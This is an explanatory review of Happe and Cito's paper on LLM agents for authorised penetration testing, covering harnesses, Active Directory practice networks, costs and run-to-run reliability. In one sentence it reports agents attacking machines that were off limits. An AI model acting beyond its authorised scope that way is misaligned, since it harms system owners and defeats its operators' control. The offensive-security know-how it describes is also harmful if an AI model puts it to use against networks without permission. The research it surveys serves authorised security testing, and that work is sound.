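# Happe and Cito's "On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing"

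## What is the paper, and what evidence does it rest on?

*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, by Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito, is a review and position paper on using large language models (LLMs) to break into computer systems with the owner's permission. LLMs are trained on large amounts of text and produce text, including commands and program code. Happe and Cito work at TU Wien, a technical university in Vienna, and posted the paper as a preprint on 1 July 2025. They review research and industrial use between 2023 and 2025 and report no new experiments of their own. They ask why models not built for hacking do well at it, and answer that much of hacking consists of recognising familiar patterns, that LLMs cope with uncertainty, and that ready-made models are cheap to use. The second half covers obstacles and possible remedies.

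The paper seems to have remained a preprint. The publication list in Happe's January 2026 slides, *LLMs for Offensive Security*, gives a journal or conference for five other papers but not for this one.

### Penetration tests, agents and practice targets

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses found. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PENTESTGPT*, divide the standard process into five phases. Testers first collect information about the target (reconnaissance) and find out which machines and services respond (scanning). They look for weaknesses in what they found, use one or more to gain access, and finally explore how far that access reaches and write a report. Happe and Cito cover only practitioners whose daily work is testing company networks and web applications, not researchers who search for previously unknown vulnerabilities.

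Most large company networks use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and permissions. It groups users and computers into domains, and anyone who controls a domain controls all the users and computers in it. Tests of company networks therefore often aim to take control of the whole domain, and testers break into single machines as a step toward that.

On its own, an LLM can suggest a command but cannot run it. Researchers turn it into an agent by placing it in a loop, in which it issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. The harness is the program that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and keeps records. Happe shows the simplest version of this loop in his slides. The harness sends the model a goal, such as administrator rights on a particular machine, and requests a command. It runs the command and checks whether the model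 has reached the goal. If not, it sends the model the history so far and requests the next command.

Researchers mostly test agents on practice targets. Many are capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, which are hacking puzzles with a known solution and a hidden token that proves success. To test agents on whole networks, researchers can use GOAD (Game of Active Directory), a public practice network with three deliberately vulnerable domains. These targets make results easy to score but leave out part of a tester's job. Deng and colleagues' benchmark, for instance, contains no secure machines, so it cannot be used to measure how often a model raises a false alarm.

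Happe and Cito divide current practice into two kinds. In vibe-hacking, a term they adapt from "vibe-coding", a person hands tasks to an LLM and stays in charge. In autonomous penetration testing, an agent plans and acts without a person approving each step. The distinction isn't sharp, because Happe and Cito expect people to delegate larger tasks until the instruction amounts to "hack system x", at which point the two kinds are the same.

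### The shortage of testers

Happe and Cito expect, based on published estimates, that ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's data for money, will cause $57 billion in damage in 2025. More testing would uncover more weaknesses before criminals do, but there are too few people to do it. They put the shortage at 4.7 million security workers, growing by 19.1% a year. The paper is motivated by the "massive need" they infer from this to make testers more effective or to automate parts of their work.

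The paper's figures for the cybersecurity workforce gap, 4.7 million and a 19.1% rise, both go back to the 2024 workforce study by ISC2, a non-profit membership organisation for security professionals. ISC2's *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) puts the gap at 4.8 million, up 19% on the year before. The regional figures on the same page add up to 4.76 million and a rise of 19.1%, so the paper's 4.7 million is the same estimate rounded down. NIST, the US standards agency, also uses 4.7 million in *Cybersecurity Workforce Demand* (2025). Happe and Cito wrongly attach the 19.1% to 2025, when it measures the change from 2023 to 2024.

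The way the gap is defined is a bigger problem than its rounding. ISC2 asked professionals how many security staff their organisations need to be properly secure, and compared the answer with the number of people available for hire. It warns that the result is "not an estimate of current job openings". The figure also covers every kind of security work, and ISC2 does not separately count missing penetration testers. The closest figure is the 24% of survey respondents who said their teams lacked penetration testing skills, fewer than named AI, cloud computing or incident response. Respondents gave lack of budget as the top reason for staff shortages, whereas a year earlier the top reason was lack of talent. This arguably helps the paper's case, because if employers cannot afford testers, cheaper tests might close the gap when training more testers would not.

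ISC2 (2025) released its next study on 4 December 2025, five months after the preprint, with answers from a record 16,029 professionals. The study gives no gap figure. ISC2 says in a research note in *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) that this is because respondents in 2024 and 2025 had ranked the need for critical skills above the need for more people. The share who reported critical or significant skills needs rose from 44% to 59%, while the share who thought their staffing level was about right rose from 30% to 34%. The 19.1% growth rate has therefore not been updated, and ISC2's data no longer show whether the gap is widening.

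Coker (2026), in *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*, reports that the firm CyberSN counted 235,786 US security job postings between January and September 2026, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025. CyberSN could not tell whether employers wanted fewer people or 2025 had been unusually strong. The drop need not contradict ISC2's gap, which measured the staff professionals thought necessary rather than the staff employers would pay for. Happe still cited the shortage as a motive in *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* (2025), a post for the Austrian grant programme netidee, where he repeated both figures and credited them to the 2024 study. A shortage of testers is plausible, and people who do the work report one, but 4.7 million is a poor measure of its size.

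### How the authors gathered their evidence

To cover academic research, Happe and Cito used Google Scholar to find surveys of offensive uses of LLMs, and cite eleven. From these they took the papers whose authors had used LLMs for penetration testing, and went through them in chronological order to see what was new in each. To cover industry, they relied on articles from two security news sites, BleepingComputer and Dark Reading, and on abuse reports in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe how criminals and state-backed groups misuse their models.

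This procedure is looser than a systematic review. Happe and Cito give no search terms and don't say how many papers they left out. Selecting for novelty also favours first successes over failed attempts to repeat them. News sites depend on what companies choose to announce, and a model provider can report only the misuse it detects on its own service.

Although Happe and Cito exclude the search for new vulnerabilities from their scope, they devote most of their account of legitimate industrial use to it. They describe Google's AI-assisted hunt for flaws in open-source software, and Sean Heelan's discovery, with OpenAI's o3 model, of a zero-day in the Linux kernel (a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so that no fix exists). These were real finds in widely used software, but the searchers had the source code, which is a different situation from finding a way through a live network.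 Happe and Cito are also inconsistent about how far industry had got by mid-2025. In their background chapter, they treat attacks that spread from machine to machine as something that academic prototypes could do and industry did not yet use. In the conclusion, they write that attackers and defenders are both "deploying first systems in production".

Much of the paper's key evidence comes from Happe and Cito's own work. They wrote three of the twelve academic papers that their history covers, one of them with a third colleague, and they rely on those three more than the number suggests. Their experiment on a practice network provided the cost figures for a complete prototype and the examples of agents attacking machines that were off limits. Their claims about how testers think rely heavily on an interview study they published in 2023. Some of this was unavoidable, since they were among the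 first in the field and few others had studied testers at work.

Happe and Cito begin their chapter on causes with the words "we speculate". Where studies are missing, they draw on experience. One of them, identified in their earlier work as Happe, worked as a professional penetration tester for 13 years and has taught the subject. Their explanations are therefore best read as an experienced practitioner's hypotheses. The evidence that LLMs can do some penetration testing is much stronger than the evidence for why they can.

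### From single machines to company networks

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, specialists did not expect agents of this kind soon. For *The Threat of AI on an Organization's Security*, Mirsky and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature and surveyed experts on how attackers might use AI. In the first version, from July 2021, they identified 33 capabilities and expected most of the effect in the early steps of an attack, such as gathering information and deceiving employees. They thought software was unlikely to navigate an environment as varied as a company's network on its own in the near future, because an attacker knows little about the network beforehand and would have to collect data and train a model elsewhere. LLMs removed that step because they come with general knowledge of common systems and learn the details of a target by reading its output. Mirsky and colleagues were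 more accurate about the longer term, predicting that attackers would adopt AI-enabled bots and that defenders would have to respond with their own.

Happe and Cito's history begins with their own July 2023 paper, *Getting pwn'd by AI*, in which they connected OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to a single, deliberately vulnerable Linux machine. The model started with an ordinary user's rights and had to obtain an administrator's. It routinely succeeded, although its commands varied from run to run and it tended to fixate on one aspect of the machine. It could take in only about 4,000 tokens (fragments of words) at a time, which limited how much earlier output the harness could send back. In a separate experiment, Happe and Cito had agents draw up plans for whole tests. The plans were realistic, but Happe and Cito had not yet connected planning to execution.

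PentestGPT followed a month later and kept a person in the loop. Deng and colleagues first tested what existing models could do unaided on 13 practice machines, whose solutions they had broken down into 182 sub-tasks. The researchers carried out each suggestion by hand and reported back the result. The models used testing tools well and interpreted the output sensibly, but they lost track of the test as a whole, focusing on the latest findings and neglecting openings they had found earlier. PentestGPT was designed to address this weakness with three modules. One keeps a tree of finished and unfinished tasks, another turns the chosen task into concrete steps, and the third condenses long outputs. The system placed 24th among 248 teams in a CTF competition.

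Models became easier to build on during 2024. The main new feature was tool calling, which lets a developer give the model a list of available actions, such as running a command on a certain machine. The model then outputs its chosen action in a fixed format, so the harness no longer has to extract commands from free text. Happe and Cito credit Fang and colleagues with first using tool calling in this field, in February 2024, to build agents that found and exploited vulnerabilities in websites. Models could also take in more text, typically 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, up from between 4,000 and 16,000. Researchers used the extra space for reference material and longer histories, and many added a separate planner or several cooperating agents.

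Early in 2025, two groups moved on to networks of many machines, where an agent must use what it learns on one computer, such as a password, to reach the next. Happe and Cito built Cochise, an agent and harness for attacking test networks, and tested it on GOAD. One component of Cochise plans and maintains the task tree while another executes the tasks, which combines the two halves of the 2023 work in one system. Singer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, took a different approach with Incalmo. Their system lets the model use high-level commands such as "scan the network", which software translates into the technical details.

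Happe compares Cochise and Incalmo in a later netidee post, *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). With Cochise, reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, did far better than standard ones. He attributes this to the strategic thinking needed to attack a network. With Incalmo's high-level commands, small models succeeded where larger models without them had failed. The two groups disagree about the remedy, but in neither case was the obstacle a lack of hacking knowledge. This fits what Deng and colleagues observed in 2023, when models knew the individual steps but lost track of the overall task.

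### What the authors do not claim

Happe and Cito judge LLMs to be capable but unreliable, since the same agent finds different weaknesses in the same network from one run to the next. They consider human oversight essential for production systems. They do not claim that LLMs equal human testers. The closest they come is reporting that Shao and colleagues concluded in 2024 that LLM-driven prototypes achieved results similar to those of people on CTF exercises.

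At least one company has credited the paper with claims it doesn't make. An undated Penligent blog post, *Unveiling the Shocking Power and Challenges of LLM‑Based Penetration Testing*, presents the paper as proof that LLMs can match "and sometimes surpass" human experts at key tasks, a comparison Happe and Cito never make. The post also cites "empirical evidence" from the paper for explanations that they call speculation, and it adds benefits they never discuss, such as filtering out false positives. It is more accurate on the obstacles, including unstable results, energy use and unclear liability, which it then presents as problems that Penligent's own product addresses.

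## Why do the authors think LLMs suit this work?

Happe and Cito give three main reasons why LLMs suit penetration testing: they are good at matching patterns, they can cope with uncertainty, and they cost little. They also mention two smaller advantages, the ability to move between kinds of task and a tolerance for wrong guesses.

### The pattern-matching argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

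1. A substantial part of a tester's work consists of recognising familiar weaknesses.
2. Companies' systems resemble one another, so the same weaknesses recur.
3. LLMs are very good at matching patterns, and their training data include many public accounts of how people broke into similar systems.
4. LLMs should therefore be well suited to penetration testing.

The evidence about testers comes mainly from *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), for which Happe and Cito interviewed professionals. Interviewees said they recognized weak points from CTF exercises, their own time as software developers, earlier jobs for the same customer, or vulnerabilities they had exploited before. They also reported finding the same insecure settings in assignment after assignment.

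Happe and Cito's main example is the vulnerability assessment. Programs often reveal their version number in a greeting or an error message, and the tester looks that number up in a catalogue of known vulnerabilities. If there is a match, and someone has already written an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw), the tester configures it for the target and runs it. The tester therefore relies on matching to recognise the relevant message, find the catalogue entry, choose the right settings, and compare the exploit's output with what a successful attack would produce. All of these steps involve short pieces of text, which LLMs handle well.

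Happe and Cito see the same thing in how testers choose a strategy. A tester who finds an outdated login method may assume that the whole network reflects the bad practices of ten years ago, and choose attacks to match. The tester is inferring general neglect from one detail and could be wrong, so this is less like looking something up in a catalogue.

Happe and Cito support their claim that targets resemble one another with an industry figure from 2020, which says that over 90% of Global Fortune 1000 companies rely mainly on Active Directory. The figure shows only that very large companies use the same product. Happe and Cito rely on the interviews for the claim that these companies also make the same mistakes in setting it up. They concede that web applications are more varied, though applications built with the same framework often have similar flaws.

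Happe and Cito's last premise is that LLMs' training data includes blog posts, incident reports and CTF walkthroughs, which are plentiful and public. They add that a walkthrough usually gives each step with its reasoning and an example command, a format close to the worked examples that developers use to train models.

AutoPenBench, a benchmark that Gioacchini and colleagues introduced in October 2024, comes closest to a direct test. Happe and Cito report that agents solved its CTF challenges when similar tasks were well documented in public. The rest of the evidence concerns either testers or LLMs, but not both. However, the agents may simply have been recalling solutions to the AutoPenBench challenges.

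Happe and Cito had checked for this in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), their first Active Directory study, because the practice network GOAD also has public walkthroughs. They searched the logs for shortcuts, such as an agent using a well-known GOAD password before finding it, and saw none, which makes crude copying unlikely. The walkthroughs may still have taught the models what tends to work on GOAD, but we would expect that kind of learning if the argument is right.

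### Two meanings of pattern matching

"Pattern matching" may mean different things in the premises about testers and LLMs. A tester who recognises a familiar weakness often has some idea of why the administrator made the mistake and what else is likely to be wrong. Researchers who call LLMs pattern matchers mean that the models produce text resembling their training data. For support, Happe and Cito cite a dispute over whether reasoning models really reason or have "merely" become better at matching patterns, and they call that research contested. Even if everyone in the dispute agrees that LLMs match patterns well, LLMs may still lack a tester's judgement.

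The argument can still hold without any claim about how LLMs produce a suitable next step. It is enough that they tend to produce one when a situation resembles documented ones. This version also implies that agents should do well on familiar material and worse on unfamiliar material.

In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer mixed evidence on whether LLMs succeed by recognising published exercises. They tested existing systems on 120 vulnerable applications from Vulhub, a public collection, and disguised the targets so that models could not recognise them as exercises. They left out puzzle-style challenges because solutions are online. Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, running Sonnet 4.5, was the best of the existing systems and far outperformed those built specially for penetration testing, so success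 did not depend on recognising a published exercise.

Some of Claude Code's weaknesses fit the prediction. It tended to write its own scripts when specialised testing tools would have been faster and covered more, and Wang and colleagues suspect that such tools appear less often in training data.

A web address containing "/node/" and a number suggests that a site runs on Drupal, a common program for managing websites. Wang and colleagues write that an experienced tester would immediately consider attacks specific to Drupal, while LLMs often miss the connection. This weakness is harder to explain than others, because linking a small cue to a well-known product is ordinary pattern matching. Perhaps the models have the association but fail to use it when nothing in the task calls for it. Either way, an agent that has read about a pattern may still fail to notice it.

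Claude Code also had trouble keeping to a plan. It might look for an exploit in one place, switch to another, download a script, and then drop it to write a new one for a different target. In one session it scanned every port (a numbered entry point to a machine), and in another only the thousand most common. In 2023, Deng and colleagues had seen models lose track of the overall test, and more than two years later a much stronger agent had a similar problem. The pattern-matching argument is therefore more convincing for single steps than for a whole test.

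Another difficulty is that Happe and Cito's argument does little to explain why LLMs became good at hacking when they did, though it helps to explain why they could. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the top scores on Cybench, a widely used benchmark of hacking skills, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models were still below 25% in late 2024. Company networks were just as alike in early 2024, and plenty of walkthroughs were already public. Newer training data may explain part of the rise, but better planning and tool use probably explain more.

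### Vulnerabilities that nobody had documented

Happe and Cito limit their argument to routine testing, so the discovery of zero-days does not directly contradict it, even though no walkthrough describes a flaw that nobody knows about. The details of the zero-days in their own survey are still informative.

When Sean Heelan found his Linux flaw with o3, he gave the model a selected part of the code, an overview of how that part worked and a description of the likely attacker. He also told it to look for one well-known class of memory error. It identified the flaw in eight of 100 runs of the same request. In November 2024 Google disclosed a memory error that its agent Big Sleep had found in SQLite, a widely used database program. Both flaws were new instances of known types of mistake. A model that has seen many examples of a mistake may recognise it in unfamiliar code, much as a tester recognises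 a bad setting in a new customer's network.

LLMs have since found far more flaws. In an April 2026 netidee post, Happe reports that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days across every major operating system and browser. The similarity of company networks can't explain results like these, because the searchers were looking for flaws in particular programs, which didn't depend on companies configuring those programs in the same way.

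If we call every such discovery pattern matching at a more abstract level, it becomes hard to name a hacking success that could count against the thesis. It seems better to read the argument as explaining why routine testing is easy for LLMs, and to accept that they can also do things it does not explain. Happe still thinks that novel targets and unusual architectures favour people, who can "notice things that weren't in the training data". That position is weaker for flaws in source code than it was in July 2025. But finding a flaw in a browser is a different task from understanding an odd company network, so the zero-days do not settle the matter for networks.

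### Coping with uncertainty

Testers rarely know exactly what they are dealing with. Tools give misleading output, an exploit may crash the server it was meant to break into, and a tester can hold a false assumption for hours without any sign that it is false. Testing also changes the network. For instance, several failed logins may lock an account that was usable a minute earlier.

A rule-based program stores facts about the network and keeps acting on them until a rule makes it stop, so its developers have to anticipate every way a fact might go out of date. An LLM works from a written description of what the agent has found. Happe and Cito say it can ignore outdated parts of that description without a special rule, but they cite no study that measures how often it does so.

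Wang and colleagues agree about the weakness of older software. They build on classical planning, which traditionally assumes that the program knows the whole situation in advance and that the result of each action is certain, but neither is true of a penetration test.

A large review of more recent work gives a much less favourable picture of LLMs. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, reports that five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. They found that agents often lose track of machines, accounts, passwords and routes when an attack moves from one stage to the next, and that they keep using outdated information or attach it to the wrong machine or account. When agents failed to move from one machine to another, the reviewers found that the cause was usually an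 outdated picture of the network, such as old credentials or routes.

This is nearly the opposite of what Happe and Cito claim. An LLM can disregard a stale fact, but the review suggests that agents often don't. Agents are better than rule-based programs at reading messy and ambiguous output, but keeping an accurate record of what that output means for the rest of the test is a separate skill. Happe and Cito conflate the two in their argument about uncertainty.

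Cochise showed both strengths and weaknesses. In one run it divided a list of users into smaller groups and spread out its login attempts to avoid locking accounts. When it detected a locked account, it commonly made a note to try again later. But it had been instructed to avoid lockouts, and it relied on an explicit task list to keep track of what to do. At other times the planning component sent the executing component a password-cracking task without the necessary data, so the executing component had to search for the data or capture it again.

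Researchers have had good results when they gave the record-keeping to other software. Wang and colleagues' system, CheckMate, stores its findings as explicit facts and lists the conditions under which each action makes sense. Planning software works out which actions are available, and an LLM picks one and carries it out. If the result couldn't have been predicted, an LLM turns the output into new facts for the planner. With this division of labour, CheckMate improved success rates by more than 20% over Claude Code, and 88% of its attempts reached an interactive session on the target.

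Incalmo, which also hands part of the work to other software, supports the same conclusion. In an early version of *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (2025), Singer and colleagues reported that LLMs using it achieved at least some of their goals in nine of ten test networks, and that even smaller models achieved all of them in five. In the figures Markovic gives from the review, Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 environments, and the strongest alternative did so in three. That gap is hard to attribute to the models' knowledge of hacking. Happe similarly writes in a netidee post that prompting an LLM "and hoping for the best doesn't work" without structured reasoning and a way to track the state of the test.

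The overall success rate depends heavily on the task. As evidence that skill at separate stages does not carry over to a whole attack, the reviewers cite PentestEval, a benchmark on which complete tests succeeded 31% of the time. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reports that in June 2026 researchers tried 19 models on 300 servers, without information about the particular targets, and the best result was 69.3%. Because the tests differ, the gap between the two figures does not measure progress.

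The tendency to lose track is not a fixed limit either. Happe's April post notes that, according to the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The uncertainty argument may therefore become truer as models improve, but it overstated what agents could do in 2025.

### Changing tasks and surviving wrong guesses

Conventional security scanners run a fixed set of checks. A scanner might list a shared folder containing a file with a password, but it won't read the file and try the password elsewhere. Happe and Cito argue that LLMs can take those steps because they are not confined to one type of task. An agent that finds a web server while testing a company network can also start testing the website.

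In the first Active Directory study, Cochise found a script containing a user's login details in a shared folder, and extracted the details every time it analysed the file. Professional testers had described searching such folders as tedious but promising, so this saves real effort. The agent was less successful with a letter between two users containing an unusual word that hinted at a password. It recognised the two names but did not connect them with the user accounts it had found, and it did not add the word to its list of possible passwords. As with the Drupal addresses, the missing step was small, and an attentive person would probably have taken it.

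Happe and Cito also argue that a limited number of hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs sometimes produce, do little harm in penetration testing, because testers already work by trying out hypotheses that may be wrong. Cochise, for example, identified that GOAD's usernames came from *Game of Thrones* and proposed passwords on the same theme. Testers who discussed this with the researchers considered it valuable.

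The study's best-known figure also seems to support the point. On average, 35.9% of Cochise's commands were invalid, with a range of 27.5% to 45.7%, yet it took over at least one user account in every run and five different accounts in all. These results come from an early version of the study, which had six two-hour runs. OpenAI's o1 did the planning and GPT-4o wrote the commands.

The agent could recover from many errors because most of them were visible. An invalid command usually produced an error message, which the agent used to correct the command. With one search tool, GPT-4o regularly used the wrong option to name the target. By luck, that option displayed the tool's help page, which explained the correct one. If the executing component could not solve a problem, the planner often suggested another approach. One password-cracking program failed in 94% of attempts, mostly because the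 agent gave it data in the wrong format, but the agent often switched to a different program. It failed to recover when the error message was misleading, as when a tool reported a network fault after a wrong password.

The result does not hold for LLMs in general. Happe and Cito tested five model configurations for the August 2025 journal version. The models without reasoning took over an average of 0.33 accounts per run, which means many of their runs took over none.

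Invalid commands are also a mild kind of error, because they fail and the agent finds out. If the agent wrongly believes that an attack has succeeded, nothing may correct it. The 2026 reviewers found that agents do accept plausible output as proof of success, and they advise against letting the same model carry out an action and decide whether it worked. Google had already built an independent check into the framework that became Big Sleep, so that a wrong hypothesis about a flaw would not count as a discovery. Happe and Cito themselves say that wrong guesses may lock accounts or crash servers. Their claim is sound for mistakes that are harmless and quickly exposed, but much weaker for the rest.

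The high error rate also fits an explanation that puts less weight on knowledge. In TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, published in November 2026, Justin Elze argues that autonomous attack software gets results through persistence and the number and breadth of its attempts, without needing novel exploits. The two explanations are compatible because familiar patterns give an agent a reasonable list of things to try, and if each attempt takes few resources, the agent can work through the list even when many attempts fail.

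## How cheap and how reliable are LLM testers?

An agent that gets results by trying many things is useful only if each try is cheap, and Happe and Cito give low cost as their third reason for the success of LLMs. But they also complain that the same agent finds different weaknesses each time it runs. The obvious remedy is to run it again, so a fair estimate of an LLM tester's cost has to include as many runs as it takes to trust the result.

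### What a run costs

The cost argument covers building, maintaining and running an agent. Model makers pay for the training, and their general-purpose models already contain enough hacking knowledge that testers don't need to train special ones. Ready-made software libraries make it fairly cheap to connect a model to a harness. Security tools also need constant upkeep, because defenders adapt and new vulnerabilities appear. Model makers do part of this work when they train the next model on newer material.

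Happe and Cito give running costs of $0.10 to $11.64, depending on the model, but no unit of time. The figures come from their first Active Directory study and appear to be hourly. In that study's replication report, the most expensive set-up, OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, cost an average of $23.28 per run. Runs lasted about two hours, and half of $23.28 is $11.64. The low end fits less well, since the cheapest set-up cost $0.26 per run, or $0.13 an hour.

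Even a $23.28 run was cheap compared with a human tester. Testers earn about $53 an hour, and their firms may charge clients $100 to $300. In the abstract of the journal version, Happe and Cito call the costs competitive with those of professionals and often much lower. But an hourly comparison assumes that an agent gets as much done in an hour as a person does.

In the 2025 paper, Happe and Cito warn that a reasoning model can run up "thousands of US$" in a few hours, and say that a model without reasoning costs 10 to 100 times less in the same prototype. The ratio matches their data, in which the o1 set-up cost nine times as much as GPT-4o alone and about 90 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. But their data don't show costs in the thousands of dollars. Their most expensive run cost $35.68, and they give no example of a larger bill.

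Bills of that size are plausible when someone runs many agents or repeats a search many times. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, had agents write exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. He limited each run to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Claude Opus 4.5, and ran each agent ten times. This was more than enough for all but the hardest task. A hundred such runs would cost about $3,000 if each reached the limit.

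Accidents can be expensive too. In an early test of Cochise, the agent printed a long list of common passwords, and feeding this useless output back to the model cost about $10. Happe and Cito then limited how much command output the harness passes to the planner.

### The Linux benchmark

Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023), in *LLMs as Hackers*, compared LLMs with a professional tester on 12 virtual Linux machines, each with one weakness. The LLMs had 60 steps to gain administrator rights. GPT-4-Turbo succeeded on four machines when it was given a record of its earlier commands, and on eight when it also rewrote a short list of known facts after each command. The professional, who had seven years' experience, succeeded on nine, and older automated tools succeeded on one or two.

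In his slides, Happe puts the cost at $13.06 for GPT-4-Turbo and about $53 to $159 for the human tester, depending on whether one counts salary or the rate a client pays. Their success rates differ by one machine, and only one person took part, so the results don't show which was better. On one of the nine machines, the tester also recognised a password from an earlier machine, so the true gap may be even smaller.

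The benchmark also somewhat supports the claim that models need no special training. When the researchers added 67,000 tokens of hacking reference material, GPT-4-Turbo solved five machines, only one more than in the basic set-up. Better record-keeping helped far more, but it took more time and money. A request to update the list of facts took 13 times as long as a request for the next command, and the text the model wrote cost three times as much per token as the text it received.

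### The 2025 runs on a company network

For the Active Directory study, Happe and Cito tested five set-ups on GOAD. They repeated each one until two runs in a row produced no new accounts or leads. The most any set-up needed was six runs, so they ran all five six times. Professional testers then went through the logs and counted the accounts that the agent had fully taken over, the near misses that failed through a trivial mistake such as choosing the wrong server, and the leads that the agent had noted but not exploited.

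Happe gives these averages per two-hour run:

| Model | Cost | Accounts taken over | Near misses | Unused leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with GPT-4o | $23.28 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 6.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $2.70 | 0.83 | 2.16 | 5.50 |
| GPT-4o | $2.59 | 0.33 | 1.83 | 3.50 |
| Qwen3 | $1.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $0.26 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 3.00 |

The o1 set-up took over the most accounts but cost the most per account, about $12.70, compared with $3.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.78 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 took over only two accounts across its six runs, and Qwen3, a small model that the researchers ran on a rented server, took over none. A client who wants to know how far an attacker could get would probably prefer the o1 set-up.

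Costs also varied widely within one set-up. In Happe and Cito's published logs, the six runs with o1 and GPT-4o cost between $9.30 and $35.68. The cheapest run took over two accounts and the most expensive only one, so a higher cost did not indicate a better test. Planning accounted for about 94% of the cost.

Happe and Cito note that the price of a million output tokens fell from $60 with o1 in January 2025 to $8 with its successor o3 five months later. An average o1 run produced about 276,000 output tokens, which cost roughly $16.60 at the old price and would have cost $2.20 at o3's price.

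### The 2026 runs

In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) ran two newer models, Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, five times each on GOAD, using a rewritten harness of only 630 lines. Each model took control of at least one of the three domains in every run, and of all three in three of its five runs. Gemini-3-Flash cost an average of $1.75 an hour and Opus 4.7 $21.35.

Opus 4.7 took over more than twice as many accounts per hour as Gemini-3-Flash, but each account cost $0.74 instead of $0.11. For a client who only wants to know whether the whole network can be compromised, these runs give no reason to pay for the more expensive model. The account figures also exaggerate the progress since 2025, because the server that controls a domain stores the credentials of all its users, and an agent that breaks into it gains many accounts at once.

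Cheaper tokens have not made the strongest models cheaper to run. An hour of Opus 4.7 in 2026 cost nearly twice as much as an hour of the o1 set-up a year earlier, although it achieved far more. The large saving came from Gemini-3-Flash, which beat every 2025 set-up and cost a little over a seventh as much per hour as the o1 set-up.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the models, because the harness changed too. By December 2025, Happe had separated the agent's knowledge from its task list and changed how it updated its plan. That version took over two of the three domains for one to two euros, though he cautioned that it "might be over-fitting", meaning tuned too closely to GOAD. In pilot runs, Happe and Cito tried mini-SWE-agent, a very simple programming agent without long-term planning. It broke into the network but did not get much further, which suggests that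 the harness still matters, though they tried it with only one model.

### How many runs are enough?

If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For that chance to reach 95%, *n* must be at least log 0.05 / log(1 − *p*).

Happe and Cito use Sean Heelan's 2025 search with o3 as an example of capability without reliability. It found the Linux flaw in eight of 100 runs. At that rate, he would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. Cochise took all three domains in 60% of its runs, and at that rate four runs are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each run lasted two hours, as in 2025, the four would cost $14 with Gemini-3-Flash and about $171 with Opus 4.7.

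But five runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. At 15%, a tester would need 19 runs, which would cost about $67 with Gemini-3-Flash and $811 with Opus 4.7. For a company, $67 is still trivial, but $811 is more than a day's pay for a human tester.

It is also doubtful that runs of the same agent are independent, since they share blind spots that more attempts do not remove. In 2025, new findings stopped appearing within six runs, but the newer models later compromised the whole network, which further runs of the old model probably would not have done.

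Repeated runs also change the target. Happe and Cito recommend rebuilding GOAD after every run because the agent's actions are invasive and destructive. A company cannot rebuild its network between tests, so a second run may start with accounts locked or servers crashed by the first. In a covert test, each extra run also makes detection more likely.

A person or program must also be able to recognise a success. This is easy on GOAD, because trying a stolen password shows whether it works. In a search like Heelan's, 36 runs would yield about three correct reports on average, and someone or something would have to pick them out from whatever the other 33 produced.

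The formula also doesn't cover what a company should conclude when an agent finds nothing. At Heelan's success rate, a single run would miss the flaw 92% of the time, so a clean result would be very weak evidence that the code was safe. In a March 2026 netidee post, Happe writes that a system that performs perfectly one time in ten is of little use to a professional. He considers consistency, rather than peak performance, one of the field's most important open problems.

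### Why results vary, and what might help

Part of the variation comes from details unrelated to security. Happe and Cito cite an experiment in which GPT-3.5-turbo's performance varied by 40% depending on the format of the background information, such as plain text or Markdown. In their own research, an LLM that judged results gave a different verdict when they required it to answer in a fixed format. A model's output can also differ between runs, even at settings that should make it identical.

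A new version of a model can also behave differently from the last, which weakens the argument that model makers take over the upkeep. A newer model's training data may cover newer attacks, but testers who switch to it have to check that their harness and prompts still work. Similarly, a small change to a prompt in the middle of an experiment may affect researchers' results more than whatever they meant to measure.

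Happe and Cito describe two groups of remedies. The first makes a single agent more reliable by having it challenge its conclusions, correct failed commands or keep better track of the test. The second combines several agents, often with another LLM to judge their results. Multi-agent systems can explore more possibilities, but Anthropic found that its system, built for research tasks, used 3.75 times as many tokens as a comparable single agent.

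For that price, a tester could run the single agent almost four times. If each run independently has a 60% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 97% of the time, and the team of agents would have to do better than that to justify its cost. If each run has an 8% chance, the team would only have to beat 27%. Teams therefore seem most worthwhile on hard problems, where a single agent rarely succeeds. They may also suit live networks, since the client goes through one test instead of four.

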